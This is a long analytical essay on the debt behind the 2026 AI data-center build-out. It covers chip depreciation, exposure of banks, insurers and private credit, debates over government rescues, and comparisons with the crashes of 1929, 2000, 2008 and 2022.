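Suppose a machine rents for $50 in its first year and costs $15 a year to run. If better chips lower the market rent by 25% a year, the machine brings in $37.50 in the second year and about $16 in the fifth. In the sixth year the rent no longer covers the running cost, so the owner switches it off. By then it has earned about $78 after running costs. If rents fall by only 10% a year, the machine is worth running for twelve years and earns about $179. An owner who paid $100 for it loses money in the first case and does well in the second.

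Assumptions about chip life and price competition are thus largely the same. Older chips are still earning money, but EconoTimes quoted Van Nieuwerburgh as warning that today's shortage "cannot establish what pricing will look like after today's construction pipeline opens." His point is hard to answer with current data because most of the new capacity isn't open yet.

Accounting can hide for a while how quickly chips lose their value. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If they turn out to be worthless after three, it has recorded only half the cost and has to write off the other $30 billion at once. The write-off uses no cash, because the company has already paid for the chips, so it doesn't directly stop the company from paying interest. But the company now needs new chips three years earlier than it planned,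 and if it borrowed over six years, it is still repaying the loan for the old ones.

### Who gets the benefit of cheaper AI?

Developers are also under pressure to lower their prices. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. That was only a tenth of the revenue the company gained, mainly from higher use. But the pressure could grow. Forlini reported that Google's newest model was taking customers from rivals and that Amazon had just released an open model, which other companies can run themselves.

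Cheaper AI may not hurt data-center owners. When computing becomes cheaper, people often find so many new uses for it that total spending rises, an effect called the Jevons paradox. One data-center developer told Van Nieuwerburgh that the line of uses waiting for computing was "12 miles long", according to 许. If prices halve and use triples, revenue rises by half. But the owners must also provide three times as much computing, so their profits rise only if the cost of providing it falls about as fast as the price.

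AI could greatly benefit the wider economy without earning its developers enough to repay the debt. If an AI tool saves a business $100 of work, competition may force the developer to sell it for $10. The business keeps the other $90, and none of that goes toward the debt. *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026) estimates that AI companies need $2.5 trillion in revenue a year to justify current spending. Ivezic converts this into 25 million jobs at $100,000 of revenue per job, or 250 million at $10,000, depending on how much of AI's value the companies keep.

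Whether AI revenue can pay for the debt is probably the deepest disagreement between optimists and sceptics. Bain's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026) argued that productivity gains alone would not justify the investment and that AI had to create new sources of growth. That may underestimate productivity gains if AI can soon do whole jobs, because employers would pay far more for that than for a tool that saves a worker an hour a day. But if four or five companies can all sell an AI accountant, its price will depend more on the cost of computing than on an accountant's salary, so employers may keep much of the savings.

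### Borrowers that don't need AI revenue yet

The hyperscalers have borrowed the most but can repay their lenders from their older businesses. Interest on $300 billion of bonds is $18 billion a year, and Alphabet's operating income was more than twice that in the third quarter alone. If the hyperscalers sold that many bonds every year for five years without repaying any, the interest would reach $90 billion a year. They could still afford that, so their shareholders would bear the cost of a poor investment rather than their lenders.

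Neoclouds don't have this protection. Hong reports that Gartner expects them to need returns from AI soon just to keep operating. Even for them, though, the next few years depend less on what AI users pay than on whether AI developers can keep raising money. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that rate, its $130 billion would last almost three years, long enough to make many payments to Oracle and CoreWeave. But its costs will grow as more of the data centers it has ordered start operating.

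OpenAI was already having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round in early December, after lowering the amount and its valuation. It plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. The rise in Anthropic's shares suggests that investors will still pay a high price for a fast-growing AI developer, but OpenAI will find it harder to attract them if its revenue stays at $50 billion.

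## Could losses on AI debt endanger the financial system?

A crash can cost investors trillions of dollars without causing a financial crisis. Morningstar reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week to November 20, but the Bank of England found that little of the trouble had spread to other markets. A crisis starts when losses make lenders unable or unwilling to lend to sound businesses. Whether AI debt could do that depends on who holds it and how much they have borrowed.

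### Who would bear the losses?

The US Federal Reserve published its first detailed look at data-center financing on November 13. It put outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion and found that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites private-credit figures from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies. The table combines these estimates with the BIS economists' January estimate of $200 billion in private AI loans.

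| Exposure | Best available size | Main gap in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other public AI debt | More than $1.1 trillion | How much each kind of investor holds |
| Largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion | How much of it is risky |
| Private credit to AI companies | More than $200 billion | Many deals since January |
| Banks' credit lines to private credit of all kinds | $220 billion, or $270–500 billion in commercial estimates | How much supports AI loans |
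| Life insurers | No reliable total | Nearly everything |
| Big technology companies' leases, contracts and guarantees | More than $3 trillion | How much they would have to pay in a slump |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some losses twice. If a bank lends to a private-credit fund and the fund lends to a data center, the same money appears in at least two rows.

**Banks.** The nearly $1 trillion in bank AI exposure covers loans to large technology companies, data-center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private-credit funds and the utilities involved in financing AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Some of these borrowers are among the world's safest. If a tenth of the money went to borrowers that defaulted, and the banks lost half of that, they would lose about $50 billion. In its June 2025 stress test,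 the Fed modeled a recession in which 22 large banks lost more than $550 billion, and all of them kept more than the minimum capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). Losses on AI loans alone would therefore probably not cause the big American banks to fail, though a bust could also cause a recession in which their other loans went bad.

A bank that lends to a private-credit fund has some protection. If the fund raises $50 from investors, borrows $50 from the bank and lends out all $100, it can lose $20 and still repay the bank, while its investors lose 40% of their money. But the bank may then reduce the fund's credit line, which leaves the fund with less to lend to anyone.

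Investors who want their money back can have a similar effect. Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from private-credit funds by the spring of 2026, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. Such funds often cap withdrawals at about 5% of their assets a quarter. If investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $1 billion, the fund pays out $500 million and they have to wait for the rest. The fund then doesn't have to sell its loans at panic prices, but it can't lend the $500 million it paid out. In November, funds were still limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than coming in, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*.

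Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, summarize the October stability report of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where both work. They point out that direct-lending funds have also agreed to provide money whenever borrowers ask for it. Borrowers tend to ask when they can't get money elsewhere, which is also when a fund's investors want to withdraw their money. The fund would then have to turn away new borrowers, including some that have nothing to do with AI.

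**Insurers.** The Fed lists life insurers among the holders of the riskier slices of data-center debt, along with junk-bond funds and other private lenders. An insurer with $100 of investments may have only $10 of capital. If $5 of those investments is in AI debt that loses 30% of its value, the insurer loses $1.50, or 15% of its capital. Insurers don't face runs like banks do, because most policyholders can't withdraw their savings overnight without a penalty. But an insurer may still have to sell other bonds to reduce its risk. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that insurers and pension funds increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so many could sell at once. This exposure is the hardest to judge because nobody seems to have published a reliable total of how much AI debt insurers hold.

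### Three or four trillion dollars of promises

The largest figures in the official reports are for financial commitments, not losses. The Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Bank of England's figure is slightly more than $4 trillion, which includes existing debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) lists the companies covered as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The Fed's seven companies also had about $800 billion of ordinary debt, and including it brings the Fed's total to about $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank of England's figure.

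Both totals count payments at face value, even though most of the money is due years from now. If a company owes $1 trillion of rent in equal payments over 15 years, the debt is worth about $690 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. In return for the rent, the company also gets a data center it may be able to use or sublet.

Guarantees are more worrying than rent because they come due when companies are least able to pay. According to 樊, chipmakers often guarantee the future value of a customer's chips so that the customer can borrow against them. If a chipmaker guarantees a value of $40 and the chips sell for only $25, it has to pay the other $15. Used chips are most likely to be that cheap when demand for computing has collapsed, and the chipmaker's own sales will be falling then too.

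The circular deals have the same weakness. The IMF reviewed 14 of them since 2023 and found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If an AI developer can't pay for what it promised to buy, its supplier loses expected sales and part of its investment together, and lenders to both companies could lose money. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that the opacity of AI financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". Investors who can't tell which companies are exposed may sell their holdings in all of them.

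### From AI shares to government bonds

Hedge funds could spread the damage to markets unrelated to AI. Many of them borrow heavily to trade government bonds, and their leverage is the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013.

A fund with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money might hold $20 of AI shares and $80 of government bonds. If the shares fall 15%, the fund loses $3 and has $7 of its own money left. If its lenders allow it to hold only ten times its own money, it must sell $27 of its remaining $97 of investments to get down to $70. Government bonds are usually the easiest to sell. If many funds sell them at the same time, governments have to pay more to borrow, and so do home buyers and companies.

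According to Morningstar, the Bank of England saw some hedge funds reduce their borrowing in the autumn, which amplified the moves in AI shares but had limited spillovers. The Bank thought a more severe shock could lead investors to sell government debt as well. Those sales would push up yields that inflation and high public debt have already raised.

### Household spending, investment and jobs

Falling share prices also affect people who own no AI debt. Shareholders cut their spending by perhaps 1.5 to 3 cents a year for every dollar they lose. (The Citi estimate for South Korean households implies about 1.5 cents.) At those rates, the $4 trillion lost in one November week would reduce spending by $60–120 billion a year if share prices never recovered. That is at most 0.6% of American consumer spending, and some of the reduction would occur abroad because foreigners own some of the shares.

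A much larger fall in stocks, on the scale of the dot-com crash, would probably cause a recession even if every bank stayed healthy. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in October 2025 that such a fall would cost American households over $20 trillion and cut their spending growth by 3.5 percentage points.

Losses could also harm the economy by reducing spending on construction and chips. Analysts expected the technology industry's capital expenditure to rise by roughly $400 billion in 2027, which equals about 1.3% of the US economy. If spending stayed flat instead, that contribution to growth would disappear, even if no company cut its budget. The loss to the United States would be smaller than 1.3%, because the companies also build in other countries and import many of their chips. South Korea and Taiwan would bear part of the loss.

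Data centers need far more workers during construction than afterward, so canceled projects would mostly cost jobs in construction and equipment manufacturing. There is no good estimate of how many. The Bank of England thinks the build-out may be raising interest rates around the world by competing for savings. If so, a slump would make it cheaper to borrow for homes and factories, which would offset some of the damage. This would take time, and it wouldn't help much if lenders were short of capital.

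### What the official reports concluded

The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" on November 26. It said that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread to another and that several weaknesses could do damage at the same time. In the same summary, it described the British financial system as resilient. Its Financial Policy Committee kept its benchmark for major banks' capital at 13% and planned to lower capital floors, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The plan to lower the floors suggests that the committee did not expect a banking crisis soon.

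The IMF published its report on October 13, the day before CoreWeave's shares crashed. It named a correction in AI shares as one of three main risks, alongside cyberattacks and a jump in government bond yields. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026) reported that these would not necessarily threaten financial stability by themselves, but that weaknesses in the financial system could amplify them until they did.

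The IMF's stress tests suggest that the world's banks as a whole would have enough capital after an AI bust. But in its adverse scenario, banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up below regulatory limits, compared with 18% a year earlier. World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the report at length, reports that American banks' exposure to private equity and private credit grew 30% this year. The IMF did not consider these loans a systemic risk on their own.

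Fed officials considered the banking system sound and company and household debt moderate. They also asked 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms which risks stood out, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in May. The survey measures which risks people in finance are thinking about, not how likely those risks are.

All of these are warnings about fragility, and none is a forecast of a crisis. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance of a severe AI slump and a 10% chance that such a slump would set off a financial crisis. The overall chance of a crisis is then 3%. If new links between AI companies and lenders raise the 10% to 20%, the overall chance doubles to 6%. That is a good reason for a central bank to speak up, but a crisis is still unlikely. Most of the official concern in 2026 was about the chance that a slump would set off a crisis, not the chance of a slump.

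Concern about the risk to the financial system grew. A year before the sell-off, the Bank of England warned that losses on AI lending could increase risks to stability if share prices fell. In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) still described the effect of an AI slowdown on financial stability as modest. By October the IMF wanted regulators to limit leverage in AI and private credit, for example by making banks hold more capital against loans to those sectors.

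### Is AI too big to fail?

If an AI bust could do this much harm, governments might feel forced to prevent one. Some people now call AI "too big to fail", a term used for banks whose collapse would hurt so many others that the government would have to save them. The largest technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025, so their shares affect most Americans' retirement savings. Investment in AI also supports economic growth, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China in a technology with military uses. Because a few companies buy from, lend to and own parts of one another, the failure of one could damage the rest.

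This question became a public argument in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. She said a government "backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", would make loans cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same equipment. She withdrew the word "backstop" within hours, saying it had muddied her point.

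David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. But in late October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and to offer loans or guarantees to manufacturers that supply them. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that month that subsidies and friendly regulation already amounted to a bailout.

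Friar was right that a government guarantee lowers borrowing costs. A risky company that pays 10% on $1 billion of debt might pay 5.5% with a guarantee, which saves $45 million a year. But the guarantee shifts the risk of default to taxpayers rather than removing it. If the company has an 8% chance of defaulting each year and 40% of the debt could be recovered, taxpayers' expected loss is $48 million a year.

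### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A failing bank is an emergency because its depositors can all demand their money immediately, and because other people's payments pass through it. CoreWeave has no depositors, and its bonds fall due on fixed dates, so a government would normally have months to see a default coming. Oracle and the other large cloud companies run systems that hospitals, banks and public agencies depend on every day, but their older businesses are profitable, and those systems would keep earning money even if AI earned less than expected.

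Sacks's argument works if one developer fails. It is weaker if investors stop funding all five at once, because they would then be looking for money at the same time. Google and Meta could still develop models with their advertising profits.

AI's weight in share indexes is a poor reason for a rescue, because repaying CoreWeave's bondholders would not give Alphabet's or Micron's shareholders their money back. To support share prices, a government would have to buy shares, as South Korea prepared to do in November, and the American market is far larger than the Korean one.

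National security is a better reason, but the military's need for working data centers, chips, models and skilled people doesn't require the current shareholders to stay rich or the current lenders to be repaid.

### Saving the company or saving the data centers

Suppose a data center cost $100 to build and its owner borrowed $80. It brings in $20 a year and costs $8 to run, which leaves $12. If the lenders are owed $18 a year, the owner defaults, but the data center is still worth running because it brings in more than it costs to run. A buyer who pays $50 for it earns 24% a year, before allowing for the aging of the chips. The old shareholders lose everything, the lenders get back $50 of their $80, and customers may notice only that a different company bills them.

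Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law is designed to let a company keep operating while it deals with its debts. Creditors have to stop collecting while a court supervises the company, new lenders can get priority over old ones, and the court can approve a sale free of most old debts. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and kept its data centers running. It emerged in January 2024 and rented much of its capacity to CoreWeave a few months later.

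A government can sometimes help by being a customer. The satellite-phone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999 after spending about $5 billion on its network. New owners bought the network for $25 million, and the Pentagon signed a two-year, $72 million contract to use it. The satellites stayed in orbit, and the original investors lost almost everything.

A change of owner would be harder at an AI developer. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, so a buyer would have to keep paying for research or stop most of it and sell access to the existing models. The staff could also leave before the court approved a sale. Half-built data centers are also a problem, because they bring in no money and someone has to pay to finish them. In a general slump there might be few buyers for any of these assets, and short-term government loans could then be useful even if the old owners got nothing.

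### What could governments do?

The Federal Reserve can lend to companies in an emergency, but since 2010 the law has required it to do so through broad programs approved by the Treasury secretary. It may not design a program to save a single failing company or lend to insolvent companies. In 2020 it bought the bonds of companies that had been investment grade before the pandemic, including some that agencies had since downgraded as far as BB−. The Fed's most obvious option, a program with the same rules, would support stronger borrowers such as Oracle but exclude those closest to default, such as CoreWeave, which S&P rates in the B category.

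Other parts of the government have more freedom to choose which companies to help. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants the government had already promised. That November the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. The Defense Production Act lets the government guarantee loans to industries it considers essential to defense. For anything much larger, the president would probably need money from Congress. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that governments have much less room to support their economies than in the past, because they already owe so much and inflation is rising again.

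The main objection to rescues is that lenders who expect one become careless, which economists call moral hazard. They also accept lower interest rates. A lender who expects an 8% yearly chance of default and a 40% recovery needs a spread of 4.8 percentage points to break even. If the lender thinks the government would step in half the time, 2.4 points is enough. Cheaper borrowing leads the borrower to build more than it should, which makes the next crash bigger.

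Bond prices suggest that lenders to the weakest AI companies were not counting on a government rescue in 2026. Insurance on CoreWeave's debt cost more than 1,300 basis points in November, and it would have cost less if sellers had expected the government to pay. Expectations of a rescue are harder to detect for the large cloud companies, because their profits would justify low interest rates even without one.

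Defenders of rescues reply that a government can save a business and still punish the people who took the risks. When General Motors failed in 2009, the U.S. government put about $50 billion into the company and got back about $39 billion. The factories kept running, but the old shareholders lost their entire investment and bondholders had to exchange their claims for a small part of the new company. Defenders also argue that refusing all help in a panic can destroy sound companies along with reckless ones, and that this can cost taxpayers more than a loan would.

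That reply is convincing for a panic but much less so for a company that built too much. The two are hard to tell apart while they are happening, and a promise like Sacks's is easy to make when no one is failing. These are good reasons to act earlier, as the IMF recommended, by limiting how much banks can lend to AI companies and the funds that finance them. Even with such limits, insurers and private-credit funds could still make the loans that banks turned down.

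## Which earlier crash does it resemble?

Commentators compared the sell-off with the crashes of 1929, 2000 and 2008. The argument that high interest rates were to blame suggests a fourth comparison, with 2022. The crash of 2000 is the closest match, because telecom companies had also borrowed to build networks before customers were paying for them, but the comparison fits CoreWeave much better than Alphabet.

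The table compares all five episodes using the same questions. The falls and recovery times for the four earlier crashes come from Kadoa's *The AI sell-off compared to well-known stock market crashes* (2026). Most of the recovery times would be shorter if these figures included dividends.

| | 1929 | 2000 | 2008 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did people buy? | Industrial, radio and electricity shares | Internet and telecom shares, fiber networks | Houses, mortgage securities | Technology shares, cryptocurrencies | AI shares, chips, data centers |
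| Who borrowed? | Investors | Telecom companies | Home buyers, banks | No single group; big technology companies had little debt | Neoclouds, Oracle, developers, hyperscalers |
| Who lent? | Brokers, banks, companies with spare cash | Bond investors, banks, equipment suppliers | Banks, money-market funds, buyers of mortgage securities | Bond investors and banks, at low fixed rates | Bond investors, private credit, banks, insurers, suppliers |
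| What broke the rise? | Higher rates, a slowing economy, forced sales (historians disagree) | Higher rates, an end to easy funding | Falling house prices, mortgage defaults | Inflation, fast rate increases | Doubts about financing, with rates already high |
| How far did the S&P 500 fall? | 86% | 49% (Nasdaq 78%) | 57% | 25% (Nasdaq 36%) | About 11% by November 23 (Nasdaq 18%) |
| How long did recovery take? | 25 years | 7.2 years (Nasdaq 15.1) | 5.5 years | 2.0 years (Nasdaq 2.3) | Not yet recovered |
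| Did the assets stay useful? | Mostly | Yes, after years of little use | Houses did | Yes | Buildings probably; chips for some years |

### 1929: shares bought on credit

On October 11, three days before CoreWeave's shares crashed, Mark (2026) asked, "What if the technology revolution is real, but the prices are still wrong?" In the same post, *In 1929, investors believed a new industrial age would keep stocks climbing*, Mark also pointed to warnings about household debt.

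The 1920s are a good comparison. Electricity, cars and radio changed American life, but shares in RCA, the leading radio company, lost about 98% of their value between 1929 and 1932.

Borrowing made the 1929 crash more severe. Many investors had borrowed half or more of the price of their shares from brokers, and these loans reached about $8.5 billion, nearly a tenth of the value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange. An investor who put up $20 and borrowed $80 lost the whole $20 once the shares fell 20%. The Dow fell 23% in two days, October 28 and 29. Brokers sold the shares of customers who couldn't add money, which pushed prices down further.

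Duprey (2026) warned on October 3, in *Is the AI Bull Market About to Crash?*, that margin debt, the money investors borrow from brokers, had reached a level that preceded some of the worst recent falls. But margin debt usually rises with share prices, so a high level is normal near any peak, including the many that were not followed by a crash. At the end of 2025 it was about $1.2 trillion, less than 2% of the value of American shares.

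South Korea, where many individuals had bought shares on credit, looks more like 1929. Even there, brokers' loans were less than 1% of the value of the KOSPI's companies.

Household debt is also a weak reason to expect another 1929. It has fallen from about 98% of US GDP at its 2008 peak to 66%, according to *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026) by Jason Furman, an economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

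The crash of October 1929 did only part of the damage. By mid-November the Dow had fallen 48% from its peak, and by April 1930 it had regained about half the loss. Then the economy collapsed, some 9,000 banks failed, and by 1932 the Dow was 89% below its peak. Most depositors had no insurance, and the Federal Reserve let the money supply shrink by about a third. A repeat would therefore need a banking collapse as well as a fall in share prices.

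Kotlikoff (2026) warned in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* that nothing guarantees a recovery within an investor's lifetime. U.S. stock prices took 25 years to regain their 1929 peak, which supports the warning, though investors who reinvested their dividends recovered much sooner.

### 2000: fiber built ahead of its customers

Most comparisons with the 2000 crash were about telecom companies rather than the websites people remember. *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past* (Sharp, 2026) retold the story of one, Global Crossing. *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026) pointed out that AI borrowing had grown fivefold since 2023.

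A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to competition, and new companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 2,000 in three years. Traffic was doubling about once a year, so it grew only about eightfold in three years.

Engineers were also learning to send many signals down one strand of glass, each in a different color of light. By 2000, commercial systems could carry 80 or more. If traffic doubles every year, an 80-fold increase in capacity takes more than six years to fill, even if nobody lays another cable. Demand was growing very fast, but supply had grown faster. By common estimates, less than 5% of the fiber was in use in the early 2000s, and the price of moving data collapsed.

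Global Crossing, founded in 1997, built a network that reached 27 countries. In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and declared the network "fully funded". It went bankrupt 221 days later, and its shareholders got nothing. The founder had already sold $700 million of stock. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for a majority stake in Global Crossing, which had once reported $22 billion of assets.

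Suppliers had made the boom look healthier than it was by lending customers the money to buy their equipment. Suppose a supplier spends $60 making equipment and sells it for $100 on credit. It records a $40 profit immediately. If the customer then goes bankrupt and repays only $20, the supplier has lost $40 on the deal and also loses any future sales to that customer.

Lucent, America's largest telecom equipment maker, had promised about $8 billion of such financing by late 2000. One of its customers, Winstar, failed in April 2001 owing it about $700 million. Lucent's shares eventually lost about 99% of their value. (Broadcom's credit to Anthropic is a present-day relative of these loans.)

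虎嗅网's *科网泡沫，最后120天* (2026) describes how the dot-com boom ended. Cisco, which made networking equipment, said orders were returning to normal. Investors began to doubt how fast the company could grow, even though it hadn't issued a profit warning. Shares in optical equipment makers weakened before the Nasdaq did. Internet companies with little revenue had been raising money by selling shares, and some of that money had gone to equipment makers. When share prices fell, the internet companies could no longer raise money this way, and the orders stopped. A court ruling against Microsoft in April made the selling worse, and the Nasdaq lost about 36% in a month.

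Thoelcke sums up the end of the telecom crash as "the lenders collected first". Lenders do rank ahead of shareholders, but many telecom bondholders got back only a small part of their money. WorldCom, the largest company to fail, had hidden billions of dollars of costs by recording them as capital expenditure.

The fiber lasted, and much of Global Crossing's network is still in use, but the profits mostly went to other companies. Google and Facebook later earned fortunes from advertising on networks they had not paid to build. Econofact calls this a profitability bust, in which the technology works but investors can't capture enough of the gains to justify what they spent.

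### Where the comparison with 2000 fits and where it fails

The borrowing resembles that before the telecom crash. According to Furman, capital spending by the five biggest AI spenders equaled about half of the cash their businesses generated in 2024 and 95% of it over the latest four quarters. New debt paid for about 9% of that spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. Neoclouds depend much more on debt and are the closest equivalent to Global Crossing.

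Share prices have also fallen much as they did in 2000. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compares seven technology companies' falls from their highs in 2000 and 2026. Intel lost 60% in 2000 and 64% in 2026, and Micron lost 63% and 53%. The seven companies lost an average of 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. In both years, investors moved into safer shares, which limited the fall in the S&P 500.

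That resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks because Mackintosh chose only companies that still exist, which leaves out Global Crossing and the other failures of 2000. Intel's fall in 2026 was also due in large part to personal computers.

Jim Cramer, a television stock commentator, said on November 6 that the sell-off "is not like 2000", though he saw a real threat in the debt (Lange, 2026, *Jim Cramer Says the AI Sell-Off "Is Not Like 2000"*). The largest builders are stronger this time because they have profitable older businesses.

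Shareholders shouldn't take much comfort from that. Cisco was profitable too, and it survived, but its shares lost nearly 90% and didn't pass their 2000 peak until December 2025.

Today's data centers are also busy, while most of the fiber laid before the telecom crash went unused. This is the best argument against comparing the two, but it applies only to data centers that are already open. Telecom companies didn't find out how much capacity they had until all the networks opened at around the same time.

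The third difference is how fast the equipment ages. A company can upgrade old fiber by replacing the electronics at each end, so cable from 1999 can carry far more data today than when it was new. The chips in a data center, however, may lose their value within a few years. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expected a bust to leave utilities and infrastructure funds with cheap assets for the next phase of growth. That seems plausible for buildings and power connections, but most of the chips would be outdated if a buyer waited five years.

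Because chips age quickly, a glut of them would clear sooner than the glut of fiber did. Unused fiber stayed in the ground and kept prices low for years, whereas owners retire old chips and may not replace them. An AI bust could therefore destroy more of the original investment than the telecom bust did and still end sooner.

### 2008: hidden leverage and bank losses

Two months before the sell-off, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against mortgages before the 2008 crisis, compared the AI buildout to that crisis. *Michael Burry Says the AI Buildout Is Repeating 2008* (Moadel, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the shenanigans are apparent today". In late 2025, Burry had accused cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming that their chips last longer than they do. The practice he alleged is more like WorldCom's accounting than the mortgage crisis, although the cloud companies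 disclose their assumptions and WorldCom committed fraud.

The 2008 financial crisis began with loans to home buyers, many of whom could barely afford them. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments. Credit agencies rated the safest claims AAA because other investors would take the first losses. Financial firms then used those claims as collateral for overnight loans.

House prices began to fall in 2006, and more borrowers defaulted than the rating agencies had assumed. Overnight lenders could no longer tell which collateral was safe, so they demanded their money back. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and banks cut lending to companies that had nothing to do with housing.

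The amount of bad debt doesn't explain the disaster by itself. Mortgages to the riskiest borrowers came to about $1.3 trillion, not much more than today's $1.1 trillion of public AI debt. Leverage made the difference. Furman writes that the firms holding the risky assets had borrowed 30 to 40 times their own money or more. A firm with $1 of its own money for every $30 of assets loses all of it if those assets fall by 3.3%. The private-credit funds that Furman examined have about one dollar of debt for every dollar of their own, so their assets would have to fall by half. (Hedge funds and life insurers have much more leverage than that.)

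Furman also argues that a crisis needs complacent investors, while today's are nervous. Lenders to CoreWeave demand about 15% interest. That makes the debt a little like shares, because investors already expect that some of it may not be repaid.

This is convincing for CoreWeave's bonds but less so for debt that investors consider safe. In 2006, many people worried about house prices, and the danger was in the AAA securities. The equivalent today would be investment-grade debt backed by a big company's payments, such as the bonds that financed Meta's Hyperion data center. Furman counts their spread of 2¼ percentage points as more evidence of caution. But that spread is far below what CoreWeave pays, so lenders could lose money on this kind of debt without having charged for the risk.

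In *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, Schmedders (2026) warned that different deals can depend on the same customer. If five loans each have a 10% chance of default, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000 when the defaults are independent, but 1 in 10 when all five depend on one customer's payments. Investors made a similar mistake about mortgages when they assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country. OpenAI's payments support debts at Oracle, CoreWeave and several developers, so the comparison with mortgages is a good one in this respect.

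### 2022: interest rates and a quick recovery

According to Ma, Solus strategist Dan Greenhaus told CNBC in October that as rates rose, investors would question the most speculative parts of the build-out first. Roughly the same thing happened in 2022, though Greenhaus didn't mention that year.

American inflation passed 9% in June 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate from near zero to more than 4% that year. Higher rates reduced the present value of profits expected far in the future, so technology shares fell furthest. Meta lost about three-quarters of its value, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. Then inflation slowed, Meta cut costs, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The S&P 500 set a new record in January 2024, before the Fed had cut rates.

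Bond prices are the main problem with the comparison to 2022. Shares and government bonds fell together that year, but in October 2026 Treasuries rose while AI shares fell. *Why are the Markets Suddenly Rejecting the Top Trades of 2026?* (Spivak, 2026) describes the same pattern in the week after the first crash, when more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Investors bought shares in utilities and makers of everyday goods instead of leaving the stock market, according to The Irish Times' *Tech sell-off deepens, dents rate hike bets* (2026). That looks more like 2000, when both of those sectors rose more than 40%.

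Debt is another difference from 2022. Meta had very little then and could wait for its shares to recover, but CoreWeave has large repayments due in 2027, whatever happens to interest rates. The comparison is therefore more useful for the hyperscalers, which can cut spending as Meta did.

### What four famous crashes can't tell us

People remember these four episodes because prices fell a long way, so they are a poor guide to how often prices fall that far. Since 1928 the S&P 500 has dropped at least 6% from a record high 56 times, according to Kadoa, and only 16 of those drops exceeded 15%. A list of crashes also leaves out the booms that ended well. Furman cited smartphones and jet aircraft as technologies that turned out not to be bubbles, according to 每经网's *前白宫经济顾问警告：若AI泡沫破裂，标普500或下跌25%* (2026).

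Choosing cases this way can make a common event look like a cause. The Federal Reserve raised rates before or during all four crashes, but rate increases don't always end booms. The Fed doubled its benchmark rate from 3% to 6% between early 1994 and early 1995, and the S&P 500 rose by about a third in 1995.

The comparison people choose often decides their answer. Someone worried about investors' borrowing will think of 1929, and someone worried about banks will think of 2008. Japan's crash of 1990 rarely came up, although Japan's main share index took 34 years to regain its record. Even good judges of value get the timing wrong. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation between three economists, Furman recalls deciding in April 2017 that Tesla was a bubble. Its shares have risen about 2,000% since then.

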